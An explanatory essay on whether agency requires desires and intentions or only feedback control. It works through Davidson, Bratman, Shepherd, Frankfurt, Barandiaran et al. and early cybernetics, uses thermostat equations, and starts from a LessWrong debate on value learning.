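# Does wanting, pursuing or building something make a system an agent? Intentional and control-theoretic accounts of agency

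## The question and the terms it needs

An agent is something that acts, as opposed to something in which events merely happen. Philosophers, engineers and AI researchers all use the word, but they disagree about what a thing needs to count as an agent. Two heated rooms illustrate the disagreement. In one, a thermostat keeps the temperature at 20 °C by turning the furnace on when its sensor reads below 20 and off when the reading climbs back. Next door the thermostat has broken, so a woman sits beside an electric heater, watches a thermometer, and switches the heater on and off by the same rule. If somebody opens a window, the heating runs for longer in both rooms. A stranger given a record of the two temperatures and of when the heating came on might not be able to tell which room had the person in it.

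Most people would still say that the woman is doing something and that the thermostat is not, or not in the same sense. She wants a warm room, believes the heater will warm it, and presses the switch for that reason. She might also get bored and fetch a jumper instead. Yet the thermostat has parts that play similar roles. Its dial sets the temperature it maintains, and its sensor registers how far the room is from that temperature. What, if anything, makes only one of them an agent?

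According to the intentional account, an agent is a system that acts on mental states such as desires, beliefs and intentions. The woman is therefore an agent, but the thermostat is not unless someone can show that it has such states. According to the control-theoretic account, an agent is a system that uses feedback to keep some variable near a target, so the thermostat is an agent too.

Ordinary usage does not settle what counts as an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* begins with a very broad sense, in which anything that causes a change in something else is an agent. A thermostat is an agent in that sense, but so are the furnace and the draught from the window. Philosophers usually mean something much narrower by agency, the performance of intentional actions, and then the answer depends on whether a thermostat can intend anything. The same entry attributes part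 of the recent interest in agency to people who refuse to equate it with intentional action. Some of them are thinking of simple organisms, which seem to act although they may have no beliefs or desires.

The woman's consciousness, intelligence and moral responsibility do not explain the difference between the rooms, because each is separate from agency. Consciousness is having experiences, and someone who lies awake listening to the rain has experiences while doing nothing. Intelligence is how well a system solves problems, and a chess player who loses every game still acts when moving the pieces. Moral responsibility concerns whether praise or blame is fair, and a two-year-old who throws a cup acts without deserving blame.

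### The exchange on LessWrong

On 15 March 2019 Charlie Steiner published a post titled "Humans aren't agents – what then for value learning?" on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Value learning is the project of having an AI system infer people's wants from their behaviour and words. Steiner denied that humans are agents because he thought that a person's behaviour, like a thermostat's, has no single correct interpretation in terms of wants for such a system to find.

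Steiner's denial was narrower than the title suggests. He accepted that people want things in the everyday sense, in which talk of wants helps to predict what they will do. He rejected the plan of telling a computer to assume that humans are agents and having it work out their values from that assumption. A month earlier, Garriga Alonso (2019), in *Ambitious Value Learning*, had announced a Cambridge reading group on the fullest version of the project, which he described as an attempt to learn, or write down, all of human values and later give them to an AI to maximise.

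An AI built to maximise human values needs them in a form it can maximise. The usual candidate is a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is. In another post, *The AI is the model*, Steiner claimed that the clumps of atoms we call humans have no one true utility function. He gave the example of his own wish to go to the gym. To help him, an AI that makes its best predictions by tracking atoms would have to recognise this wish from his atoms. It could do so only by describing him at a suitable level of abstraction, and Steiner thought that no level was uniquely right.

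A commenter on the 2019 post objected, and started from the person who builds the AI instead of the person whom the AI studies. The reply takes up only a few lines and makes three claims:

1. Wanting something makes you an agent with respect to that thing.
2. Whoever builds an AI wants something from it, and is therefore an agent with respect to what they want from it.
3. Models of humans based on control theory could not produce control theory, since people who merely acted on stimulus and response would not spontaneously write a book about it.

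The phrase "with respect to" makes agency relative to a subject matter. The woman with the heater is an agent with respect to the warmth of her room, but she need not be one with respect to the colour of her neighbour's front door, which she may never have thought about. An agent in this relative sense need not have a complete and consistent set of wants.

The second claim applies the first to people who build AI systems. It also assumes that they want something from those systems. The commenter defended this assumption by saying that a person who wanted nothing would have no reason to build an AI or to refrain from building one.

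The third claim is about theories rather than builders. Control theory is the branch of engineering that deals with devices such as thermostats. Some psychologists have used it to describe people, who also invented it. The commenter asked for a model of humans that is "generative" enough to generate itself, meaning roughly that someone who applied the model to the human race would expect humans to create that model. The commenter concluded that any model that passes this test will treat at least some humans as agents. This type of argument, that a theory of people fails because it cannot account for the people who proposed it, can be called a self-application argument.

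Neither Steiner nor the commenter began by defining "agent", and such omissions are common on the forum. A comment on another LessWrong post, *agency is not a natural kind*, described the general sense of the word in AI safety as goal-directedness together with something like a search for coherence or strategic planning. The discussion there also numbered several senses of the word and warned that a thing can be an agent in two of them but not in a third. On the loose general usage, the thermostat would not count as an agent even if one granted that it has a goal, because it does not plan, while the woman with the heater does, if only a little.

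### The vocabulary of control

The third claim turns on control, and the words for control come from engineering, where they have fairly exact meanings.

A *set point*, sometimes called the reference value, is the target value that a controller compares with what it measures. If an oven's dial is set to 180, the set point is 180 even while the oven is heating up and its sensor reads 90.

*Negative feedback* is an arrangement in which the gap between a measured value and a target drives action that shrinks the gap. A person under a shower supplies the everyday case. The water feels too cold, so she turns the tap towards hot, waits, finds the water slightly too warm and turns the tap back a little. Each turn changes the water, the water changes what she feels, and what she feels decides the next turn. In symbols, if *r* is the set point and *m* the measurement, the gap is *e* = *r* − *m*, and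 the controller pushes *m* up while *e* is positive and down while *e* is negative. (A thermostat wired only to a furnace does half of this. It can add heat, but it has to wait for the room to lose it.)

The word "negative" means that the push works to reduce the gap. Feedback is positive when it widens the gap, as when a plumber has swapped the pipes and a bather who trusts the markings on the tap makes cold water colder.

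Control without feedback means working out the right action beforehand and carrying it out whatever happens. Stevens (2007), in *Control Systems*, lists the obstacles to this. We may not know exactly how the process behaves, and mass-produced items vary within their manufacturing tolerances. Wear, ageing and temperature change the process over time. Outside influences also affect the result, such as gusts of wind catching an antenna dish.

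The controlled variable is the quantity that the controller holds near its set point. A *disturbance*, such as the gust of wind, is an outside influence that would move that variable if the controller did nothing. For a cyclist trying to keep a steady speed, the speed is the controlled variable and a headwind is a disturbance, because it would slow her down if she pedalled no harder.

In *Living Control Systems*, the psychologist Marken uses the example of a thermostat in a room where the number of people varies. People give off heat, so without a thermostat the temperature would change as they came and went. Marken points out that a controller often cannot detect the disturbances it counteracts. The thermostat cannot count the people, but it does not need to, because it measures the temperature, which their heat has already affected.

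Marken defines control as acting to achieve "intended or goal results" despite such disturbances, and he applies the definition to both thermostats and living organisms. A defender of the intentional account would question the word "intended", because if a thermostat can have intended results just by holding a temperature, the definition already settles much of the dispute.

In a *stimulus-response model*, each input triggers an output, with no target and no comparison. A doorbell rings when someone presses the button. The bell doesn't detect whether anybody comes to the door, and it rings no louder if nobody does. A heater could work the same way, with a switch in the door frame that runs it for ten minutes whenever someone walks in. It would run even if the room was already warm enough, whereas a thermostat would leave the heat off.

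The two designs are easy to confuse, since a thermostat also has an input and an output. William Powers, who built a theory of behaviour on feedback control, thought his fellow scientists habitually made this mistake. In *The Dispute Over Control Theory* (1993), he wrote that behavioural scientists who see "input" and "output" on a diagram of a control system naturally read them as sensory input and behavioural output. The system then looks to them like an ordinary stimulus-response device with a feedback loop added.

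His own diagram shows two influences on the controlled quantity, the system's output and the disturbance. The sensor therefore picks up the combined effect of what the system has just done and what its surroundings have done. A doorbell's button, by contrast, is pressed only by the visitor's finger. This distinction matters for reading the third claim because the commenter on Steiner's post named both control theory and stimulus and response in the same sentence.

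### Goals and desires

The words for wanting are less settled, and here a definition has to be partly a decision.

A system is *goal-directed* if it tends to reach or keep some outcome from many starting points and despite interference, whether or not anything in the system represents that outcome. A dog chasing a ball, for example, will run round the sofa or under the table, and will try the kitchen if someone shuts the door to the garden. The definition also covers a marble in a bowl, which comes to rest at the bottom from wherever one drops it and returns there after a nudge, though hardly anybody would call the marble an agent. That is a reason to keep "goal-directed" and "agent" as separate terms and not assume that every goal-directed system is an agent.

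A *desire* is any state that represents an outcome and moves a system towards it. It need not involve a felt urge. Someone with a dental appointment at nine may feel no longing to go, but she still has a desire to be there at nine, because something in her represents that outcome and gets her to leave the house. To represent an outcome is to stand for it, which is possible before the outcome exists. A shopping list with "milk" on it represents milk that is still in the shop. The list is not a desire, because it does not move anyone by itself. The marble has no desire either, because although it moves towards the bottom of the bowl, nothing in it represents the bottom.

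Real cases are harder to sort than marbles and lists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kim Sterelny argues that we can sometimes replace a plausible explanation in terms of desires with an equally good one in terms of drives, which are more basic mechanisms that need not represent anything. An animal that starts searching whenever its energy runs low, and stops when it has eaten, might have a desire for food. It might equally have one drive that starts it moving and another that stops it, with no internal state that represents food. It would ordinarily behave much the same either way.

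The thermostat's dial raises the same difficulty. The dial is set to 20, and its position makes the furnace run until the room is at 20. If that position represents a warm room, the thermostat has a desire by the definition above, and under the first of the commenter's claims it is an agent with respect to the temperature. But the 20 may mean something only to the people who read the dial, in which case the dial's position doesn't give the thermostat a desire.

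## Agency as acting on desires and intentions

Whether a thermostat's dial gives it a desire matters only if agency has something to do with desires. The best-known argument that it does, in Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), starts with a man who flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson held that the man does only one thing, which we can describe in four ways. He does it intentionally under the description "flipping the switch" but not under the description "alerting the prowler", because he doesn't know anyone is there. Alerting the prowler is still something he does, since it is the same event as flipping the switch.

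This is the standard conception of action, which Davidson shared with the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who had published her account in 1957. An event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description. Suppose the man had stumbled in the dark and hit the switch with his elbow. The light would still have come on and warned the prowler, but the man would not have hit the switch intentionally under any description, so hitting it would merely have been something that happened to him.

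The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Davidson's view that the man performs one action with Alvin Goldman's view that he performs four, and that flipping the switch generates the other three. On both views, the unintentional action depends on an intentional one. The phrase "under a description" also serves partly the same purpose as "with respect to" in the LessWrong comment. The man acts intentionally with respect to the light but not the prowler.

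### Reasons as causes

Anscombe and Davidson both held that flipping the switch is intentional because the man does it for a reason. They took from Aristotle the idea that we can lay out such a reason as a short piece of practical reasoning. One premise gives the goal (a lit room) and the other gives a way of reaching it (this switch works the light). Davidson matched the first premise to a "pro-attitude", his term for anything from an urge to a sense of duty, and the second to a belief. He called this pair of mental states a primary reason.

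He then claimed that the primary reason causes the action. The woman with the electric heater from the previous section illustrates why he wanted causes. Suppose she wants a warm room and would also like to annoy the flatmate who pays the electricity bill. She believes that pressing the switch will do both, so she has two reasons to press it, but she might press it only for the warmth. On Davidson's view, the warmth is her reason because her desire for warmth caused her to press the switch and her desire to annoy the flatmate did not.

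The resulting theory is the standard causal theory of action. It holds that something is an intentional action if it is caused in the right way by mental states that make it reasonable from the agent's point of view. Some philosophers accept the standard conception but reject this theory, because they think a reason explains an action by revealing its goal, not by causing it. They are a minority, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry on action calls causalism possibly the most widely accepted theory of intentional action.

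### Why intentions are not just desires and beliefs

In 1963 Davidson thought that having an intention was just having a suitable desire and belief. He later changed his mind, and most philosophers of action now agree with his later view. In 1987 Michael Bratman made the most influential case against reducing intentions to desires and beliefs, based on how people use intentions before they act.

A woman is thinking in March about moving to Lisbon in September. She wants to go, but she also wants to stay near her mother. She can rationally have both desires even though she can't satisfy both, but it would be irrational for her to intend both to go and to stay. Once she intends to go, she treats the matter as settled. She then has to work out when to give notice at work and what to do with her flat, which she would not have had to do if she merely wanted to live in Lisbon. She also stops considering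 options that don't fit with going, such as a two-year lease on a place near her mother.

Intentions resist reconsideration. Suppose a woman decides in March to move house in the summer. On a bad day in May, her strongest desire may be to stay. If her strongest desire settled what she did each day, she might cancel the removal van in May and try to book it again in June. Because she intends to move, she keeps to her plan unless something gives her reason to reconsider it. An intention can also be incomplete. In March she doesn't need to know which street she will live on, only that she will have to find somewhere by the summer.

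People need intentions to carry out projects that last months, because they can't work out every step at the start and don't have time to reconsider the whole project each morning. Other people rely on these intentions too. An employer can reasonably hire a replacement for a worker who intends to leave, but not for one who only sometimes feels like leaving.

A defender of the reduction could reply that her intention is just a desire not to reopen the question, together with a belief that she will go. But on the bad day in May, she would only have to weigh that desire against her others. The reply also would not explain why it is a mistake to intend two incompatible things but not a mistake to desire them.

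### Wanting without acting

Idle wishes count against the claim, made by the commenter on Steiner's post, that wanting something makes you an agent with respect to it. A football supporter may badly want her team to win a match on the other side of the world, although she can do nothing about it. Somebody else may wish that it had not rained at a wedding last year. Both of them want something, in ordinary English, but neither is an agent with respect to the score or the rain.

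The previous section's definition of desire, which excludes a wish that moves nobody, could protect the claim, but only by making it much less informative, because the definition already includes the movement that was supposed to follow from wanting. The claim also faces a harder case, in which a desire brings about the outcome it represents and there is still no action.

Davidson described such a case in 1973. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen and the other man falls. The climber's desire and belief gave him a reason to loosen his grip and also caused his hands to loosen, yet he did not let go intentionally, as the man at home did when he flipped the switch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells the story with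 an intention in place of the want, and reaches the same conclusion. Adding Bratman's intentions to the theory therefore does not remove the difficulty.

Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. In the climber's case, the chain goes wrong between the mental state and the movement, so he performs no action at all. It can also go wrong later, as in Roderick Chisholm's example of a nephew who means to kill his uncle for the inheritance. While driving to his uncle's house, he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The nephew acts, because he is driving the car intentionally, but he does not kill his uncle intentionally.

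The standard theory excludes both cases with the words "in the right way", so it needs an account of what the right way is. Davidson doubted that anyone could give one, and suggested treating the theory as stating necessary but not sufficient conditions for action. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, defends this defeatism as a valuable insight. Goldman thought the question was for empirical research, but most causal theorists since then have thought they had to answer it themselves.

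### Shepherd's repair

Joshua Shepherd argues that the deviant cases lack control. In *The Contours of Control* (2013), he discusses a case similar to the climber's, in which a philosopher intends to knock over a glass to distract a commentator. The intention upsets the philosopher so much that his hand shakes uncontrollably and knocks over the glass.

Saying only that the philosopher lacked control does not help, because the explanation is circular if control means that an intention causes behaviour in the right way. Shepherd avoids this circularity by first asking what it is to *have* control, which he measures by success over many possible attempts.

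He introduces the measure with a baseball player called Frankie, who usually strikes out. Frankie shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run, swings, and hits one. His intention caused a result that perfectly matched his plan, but we hesitate to credit him with much control, because he almost certainly could not do it again if the ball came in one mile per hour faster or an inch higher, or if his muscles were a little more tired.

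The degree of control that a person has over something, on this view, is a success rate:

*control* = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

The attempts are counterfactual. They are the attempts the person would make to carry out the same intention across a large and well-chosen range of circumstances. In Shepherd's example, a darts player named Bill aims for the bullseye in 100 such circumstances. He hits it 11 times, so his control over hitting the bullseye is 0.11. He lands within one inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times, so his control by those looser standards is 0.46 and 0.82.

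Shepherd can now say what the right way is. An intention causes behaviour in the right way if two conditions hold:

- The behaviour matches the intention about as closely as that person's behaviour normally does across the range of circumstances.
- The behaviour comes about by the route that normally produces the person's successes at that level.

The shaking hand does not reliably knock over the glass. It would usually miss if the glass were a few inches to the left or the tremor were slightly different. When the philosopher knocks over a glass on purpose, he reaches out and pushes it. We can treat the climber in the same way, since people who drop things on purpose normally open their fingers rather than lose their grip through nervousness.

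The measure also separates control from the strength of a desire. Shepherd imagines Nic, a basketball player who makes 91 per cent of his free throws. With his team one point behind and no time left, Nic tries as hard as he can and misses because he is frightened. He needed the ability to calm down and take his normal shot, and a stronger desire to score would not have helped. A single success doesn't settle how much control a player has either. Shepherd denies that a player who makes half his free throws exercises more control when he sinks one than when he misses the next, if the only difference is random noise.

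Shepherd's account depends on which circumstances count as well chosen, and his test, whether they give an interesting measure of the person's control, leaves much to judgement. His later chapter *Non-deviant Causation* tries to specify these circumstances more tightly by deriving them from a causal model of the agent, the plan and the situation. Reliable deviance is harder to exclude. A climber's nerves might fail in the same way whenever he thinks of letting go, so that he drops the rope every time. His success rate would be perfect and the causal route would be normal for him, but he still wouldn't seem to be letting go. Shepherd could reply that the climber lacks flexibility, since he could not choose the moment or stop halfway. That seems right, but control would then require more than a high success rate.

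Even with this gap, the repair changes how the two accounts of agency relate, because the intentional account now needs control as well as mental states. Shepherd even says that something unable to control anything is not an agent. But he does not hold that whatever keeps a variable near a target is an agent. The control he measures serves a motivational state, such as an intention or a desire, that must represent the outcome, so even a thermostat's high success rate would not be enough by itself. Shepherd's control also need not involve feedback during the attempt, as when Bill throws a dart and cannot correct it after it leaves his hand.

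Some philosophers think that a person can have the desire, the intention and the control and still not fully take part in the resulting action. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other agents in having desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to be moved by that desire. David Velleman concluded from such cases that the standard theory leaves out the agent, because people can disown the attitudes that cause their actions. Alfred Mele replied that the smoker who gives in does take part in the action, though in a defective way. Mele's reply seems better, at least for the question of what makes something an agent at all, because reluctant smokers still light their own cigarettes.

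### Acting without desires

Frankfurt also gave a reason to doubt that agency requires desire. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), he set out to explain the difference between what an agent does and what merely happens to it, and he found that difference in creatures much simpler than people. As an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy relates, a spider walking across a table directly controls its movements. Frankfurt compared this with a spider whose legs move in the same pattern because a boy has tied strings to them and is pulling. Only the first spider is walking, and we can see this without deciding whether spiders have desires or beliefs.

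Frankfurt thought the difference is guidance. An agent guides a movement if it is ready to compensate when something interferes. In his example, a driver coasting downhill might not touch the controls if he is happy with the car's speed and direction, but he is still guiding the car because he is prepared to steer or brake. This also fits the climber, who was not guiding his hands when they loosened. Frankfurt objected that the standard theory focuses on the causes of a movement and leaves out what the agent is doing during it.

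The argument works only if spiders act but have no intentions, and the second claim is open to question. The lecture notes *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* ask whether we are sure that spiders lack intentions, and point readers to research on spider cognition. Davidson could not have made this reply, because he held that only creatures with language have the relevant attitudes. He would have to deny that spiders or dogs act. Other philosophers attribute mental states to animals whenever doing so best explains their behaviour.

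Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, goes further than Frankfurt's example requires. He proposes abandoning attempts to rescue causal theories and building an account of action on the intuition that control is what identifies agency. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021), a critical review sympathetic to the idea of guidance, finds problems in the existing versions of the theory, which try to distinguish actions from mere bodily movements without treating psychological states as causes. It recommends Anscombe's approach instead.

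### Bacteria

A bacterium is a cleaner test, since hardly anybody would say that it represents its goals. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), argue that a bacterium swimming towards food is an agent all the same. They list three conditions, which they take to be jointly sufficient and each necessary:

1. *Individuality*. The system marks itself off from its surroundings, and does not depend on an observer to draw the boundary.
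2. *Interactional asymmetry*. The system is an active source of what passes between it and its environment.
3. *Normativity*. It regulates this activity by a norm of its own, so that it can succeed or fail.

They apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individual? | Source of the activity? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
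| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second condition is the hardest to make exact. Using more energy than the environment does not capture it, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Barandiaran and colleagues compare someone who dives off a cliff into the sea with someone who falls off it. For nearly the whole descent the physics is the same. They express the difference in three equations:

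d*S*/d*t* = *F*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*<sub>T</sub>(*S*)

*S* is the state of the system, *E* is the state of the environment, and *Q* is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical, since the system and the environment each change in a way that depends on both. The third is asymmetrical, since the state of the system changes some of the conditions, *p*, during a limited period *T*. The diver uses her muscles to go from standing on rock to falling through air, and gravity then pulls her down. The person who slips undergoes the same change of conditions without having regulated it.

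The norm for a bacterium comes from how it stays in existence. The bacterium consists of chemical processes that depend on one another and would run down in isolation. Swimming towards food helps keep them going, so the bacterium needs to do this and can fail to. It need not represent its goal internally.

This does not establish the control-theoretic account, because a thermostat regulates temperature but fails the third condition. Its target comes from whoever set the dial, and its activity does nothing to keep it in existence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy infers that no artificial system has even minimal agency on this view, because it reads the view as requiring metabolism. But the paper's definition also allows networks of other processes, such as patterns of brain activity or social habits, and the paper states that life is sufficient but not necessary for agency. The definition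 therefore allows artificial agents in principle, though they would need much more than a thermostat's sensor and switch.

People often act against their own survival, as hunger strikers do. The definition can accommodate such actions only because it includes psychological and cultural norms as well as biological ones. Including these norms makes the definition more plausible for human beings, but it makes it harder to say in advance which norms count as a system's own.

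### Skilled habit

Some skilled human actions also seem to be counterexamples. An experienced driver changes gear without thinking about it, and a jazz musician responds to a phrase before she could have planned her response. Some philosophers argue that explaining such skills by mental representations would require an implausible number of very specific ones, and that dispositions to respond to the situation explain them more simply.

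Defenders of the standard theory answer that desires and beliefs need not be conscious to cause an action. Davidson gave the example of a cook who adds spice to a stew to improve the taste. The cook need not have gone through any reasoning, as long as he would have reasoned from his desire and belief to adding the spice if he had been aware of them. The driver also does not need a separate desire for each movement of the gear stick, because her desire to get to work can trigger well-practised routines.

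This answer is convincing for the driver, who would not be changing gear if she had no reason to go anywhere. But it shows only that skilled habits usually serve desires, not that desires guide each movement. A few philosophers want to explain *all* agency without representations, but they have trouble explaining the woman moving to Lisbon. In March she is already acting on an arrangement for September, and it is hard to see how she could if nothing in her represented it.

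### Two readings of "agency needs desire"

Defenders of the standard theory can also accept the spider and the bacterium as agents. They can say that there are several kinds of agency and that their theory covers only intentional agency, so the simpler kinds are not counterexamples. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly arranges behaviour in levels. The levels rise from involuntary behaviour to the goal-directed activity of Frankfurt's spider, then to intentional action, and finally to the autonomous action of self-conscious people. The defenders' reply is good, but the claim that agency needs desire then applies only to intentional agency.

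On the broad reading, only things with desires can act. This excludes the bacterium and any animal moved entirely by drives. How much else it excludes depends on what a desire is. If desires require language, as Davidson thought, no nonhuman animal can act. On the wider definition from the previous section, many animals probably have desires, and the thermostat may have one too. Either way, a defender of the broad reading has to find desires in Frankfurt's spider or say that its walking is no more an action than being pulled about on strings.

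On the narrow reading, only intentional action requires desires. The bacterium is then not an intentional agent, but it may be a simpler kind of agent. This reading is much easier to defend, since none of the counterexamples counts against it. It also rules out much less. If a thermostat has no desires, it cannot act intentionally, but this reading leaves open whether it is an agent.

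## Agency as feedback control

The best-known argument for counting a thermostat as an agent came from weapons research. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as action that reduces the difference between the current state and an intended one. Engineers already used this principle in thermostats and steam-engine governors. Wiener and Bigelow, together with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, extended it to animals and people.

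Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, wrote about purpose rather than agency, but anyone who thinks that to act is to pursue a purpose can get an account of agency from their paper. They deliberately ignored what goes on inside an object. Behaviour, for them, was any change in the object relative to its surroundings that an outsider could detect, and they sorted it by a series of divisions:

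| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object supply the energy? | Active | Passive, like a thrown object or a soaring bird |
| Can we interpret the behaviour as directed at a goal? | Purposeful | Purposeless, like a roulette wheel |
| Do signals from the goal modify the behaviour along the way? | Feedback, like a target-seeking torpedo | No feedback, like a snake striking at a frog |
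| Does the behaviour anticipate where the goal will be? | Predictive, like a cat running to where a mouse is heading | Non-predictive, like an amoeba following a source |

Rosenblueth and his colleagues defined a goal as a final condition in which an object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo has such a goal, which is to hit a ship. A clock does not, even though a clockmaker designed it for a purpose, because its hands are not moving toward any particular final position. A gun does not have one either, because it works the same way whether someone aims it at a target or fires it at random. Rosenblueth's group therefore called the torpedo intrinsically purposeful, although Hans Jonas later objected that such a machine serves a purpose without having one.

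They also divided prediction into orders. A cat chasing a mouse needs to foresee only the mouse's path, while someone throwing a stone at a moving target must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. They suggested that people might differ from other mammals partly in being able to make higher-order predictions. Such predictions seem to require some internal model of what will happen.

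Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's central claim was that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require" negative feedback, because to reach a goal an object needs signals from it at some time. This fits badly with their own classification, which counts a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful behaviour without feedback. The strike is so fast that nothing the snake sees after starting could reach its muscles in time. Perhaps they meant only that the snake has to see the frog beforehand. But a signal that only sets off a movement is just a stimulus, of the kind a doorbell receives when someone presses it.

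The stricter claim in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" is easier to defend. The paper reserves the word "teleological", which traditionally means directed at an end, for behaviour that depends on the remaining error, the difference between the object's present state and its goal. Scientists had distrusted teleology because it seemed to let a future event cause a present one. A homing torpedo avoids this problem because it turns in response to the ship's current position, not the future explosion.

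The paper's most striking evidence is a comparison between a patient trying to drink a glass of water and a machine following a moving light. When someone decides to drink, the movements follow without her choosing which muscles to contract. A patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull, can make the same decision, but as the glass nears his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. The machine can fail in the same way if it overshoots, gets a strong signal to turn back, overshoots further on the other side, and eventually loses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to manage this kind of feedback. The parallel is good evidence that people use feedback to carry out an action, but weaker evidence that feedback makes the movement an action, since the patient who spills the water was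 still trying to drink it.

### How the loop works

*The Things We Do*, a later book on purposeful behaviour, complains that these early discussions did not explain how a system brings about a steady result by varying its actions when it cannot predict the disturbances. It notes that "purpose" hardly appears in the index of Wiener's *Cybernetics*, except as part of "purpose tremor", a medical condition. Two equations supply much of the missing explanation:

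*o* = *G*(*r* − *p*)

*p* = *o* + *d*

Suppose a thermostat controls a heater whose power varies smoothly rather than switching on and off. The set point is *r*, and the thermostat measures the room temperature, *p*. The disturbance, *d*, is the temperature the room would have without heating, and the output, *o*, is the number of degrees the heater adds. The gain, *G*, is the number of degrees the heater adds for each degree that *p* is below *r*.

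Each equation depends on the other, because the temperature determines the heating and the heating helps to determine the temperature. To find where the room settles, we put the first equation into the second:

*p* = *G*(*r* − *p*) + *d*

*p* + *Gp* = *Gr* + *d*

*p* = (*Gr* + *d*)/(1 + *G*)

Let *G* be 50 and *r* be 20 °C. On a cool night, when the unheated room would be at 5 °C, *p* is 1005/51, or about 19.7, and the heater adds about 14.7 degrees. On a freezing night, when the unheated room would be at −5 °C, *p* is 995/51, or about 19.5, and the heater adds about 24.5 degrees. The disturbance has changed by 10 degrees and the heater's output by nearly as much, but the room is only 0.2 degrees cooler.

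Raising the set point by 2 degrees warms the room by about 1.96 degrees, whereas 2 degrees of milder weather would warm it by only about 0.04. The temperature follows *r* and barely changes with *d*, which is the main reason for calling *r* the system's goal.

The room never quite reaches 20 °C on these nights, because the heater runs only while the room is below that temperature. A higher gain makes the gap smaller. With a gain of 1, the heater would barely control the temperature, and the room would settle at 12.5 °C on the cool night and 7.5 °C on the freezing one. But a heater takes time to warm a room, and if the gain is too high for the delay, the temperature can overshoot and swing back and forth like the patient's hand. The equations leave this out because they describe only the temperature at which the room settles, if it settles.

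### Why control is not stimulus and response

The thermostat has no outdoor sensor and responds to the room temperature, which hardly changes. A researcher who recorded only the weather and the heating would find that the heater adds about 0.98 degrees more for each degree the night gets colder, and could easily mistake the cold weather for the stimulus. The researcher would also learn little about the thermostat's inner workings, because doubling the gain would change the 0.98 only to 0.99.

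We could build a heater that really does respond to the weather. It would have a sensor outdoors and a rule for how much heat to add at each outdoor temperature. If the rule is right, the room will be at exactly 20 °C on both nights, which is slightly better than the thermostat manages. The difference appears when something happens that the rule does not cover:

| Situation | Thermostat adds | Room with thermostat | Weather-driven heater adds | Room with weather-driven heater |
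|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool night | 14.7 | 19.7 | 15 | 20 |
| Freezing night | 24.5 | 19.5 | 25 | 20 |
| Cool night, and guests warm the room by 3 degrees | 11.8 | 19.8 | 15 | 23 |
| Cool night, and the heater works at half strength | 14.4 | 19.4 | 7.5 | 12.5 |

The thermostat copes with the guests, as in Marken's example, and with the weak heater. The weather-driven heater could do so only if an engineer had anticipated each problem and added a sensor for it.

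The room stays near 20 °C only because the heating changes what the thermostat measures next. A defender of stimulus-response models might reply that the thermostat also follows a fixed rule, *o* = *G*(*r* − *p*), which determines how much heat to add for a given room temperature and dial setting. That is true of the thermostat considered by itself, but if we moved it to the garden and left the heater indoors, the same rule would no longer control the room's temperature.

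The commenter on Steiner's post therefore conflated two kinds of model. Perhaps people who merely responded to stimuli would never write a book about control theory, but this does not show that systems which act to reduce errors would never write one. The third claim needs a separate argument against such systems.

### Taylor against Wiener

None of this proves that the thermostat has a purpose. Powers placed the 1943 paper in a middle ground between the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who thought science had discovered forces that merely make a mechanism seem alive, and Abraham Maslow, who credited fulfilled people with higher "metamotivations". Philosophers were less sure than Powers that this middle ground existed.

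Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, attacked almost every definition in the paper. He pointed out that if behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, a perfectly still object behaves whenever other things move around it. He also objected to the use of "correlation" in the definition of a goal. The word seemed to him to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relation, and almost any process ends with something in some relation to something else. A clock, for example, eventually runs down, perhaps at ten past four, and the definition does not explain why this was not its goal all along.

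Taylor suspected that we cannot pick out an inanimate thing's goal without tacitly relying on human purposes. When the torpedo explodes, for example, it destroys both the ship and itself. We call only the ship's destruction its goal, perhaps because we know what the navy wanted.

Feedback answers part of this objection. The torpedo steers by its error relative to the ship, and nothing in it measures how close it is to its own destruction. But Taylor also paraphrased negative feedback without mentioning goals. He wrote that an object has it when the effects of its behaviour act back on the object to oppose whatever it is doing. If that is all feedback is, something else must determine the goal.

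Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor in the same year. They argued that purpose is a useful scientific concept only if we can recognise it from what a thing does, without speculating about what the thing is made of. On this view, we have no grounds for denying a purpose to a machine that behaves as a purposeful person does. They asked readers to imagine a car that follows a man along a road, apparently to run him down. The driver might be a person or a mechanism with suitable sensors and controls, but they thought this would make no important difference to an analysis of the car's behaviour.

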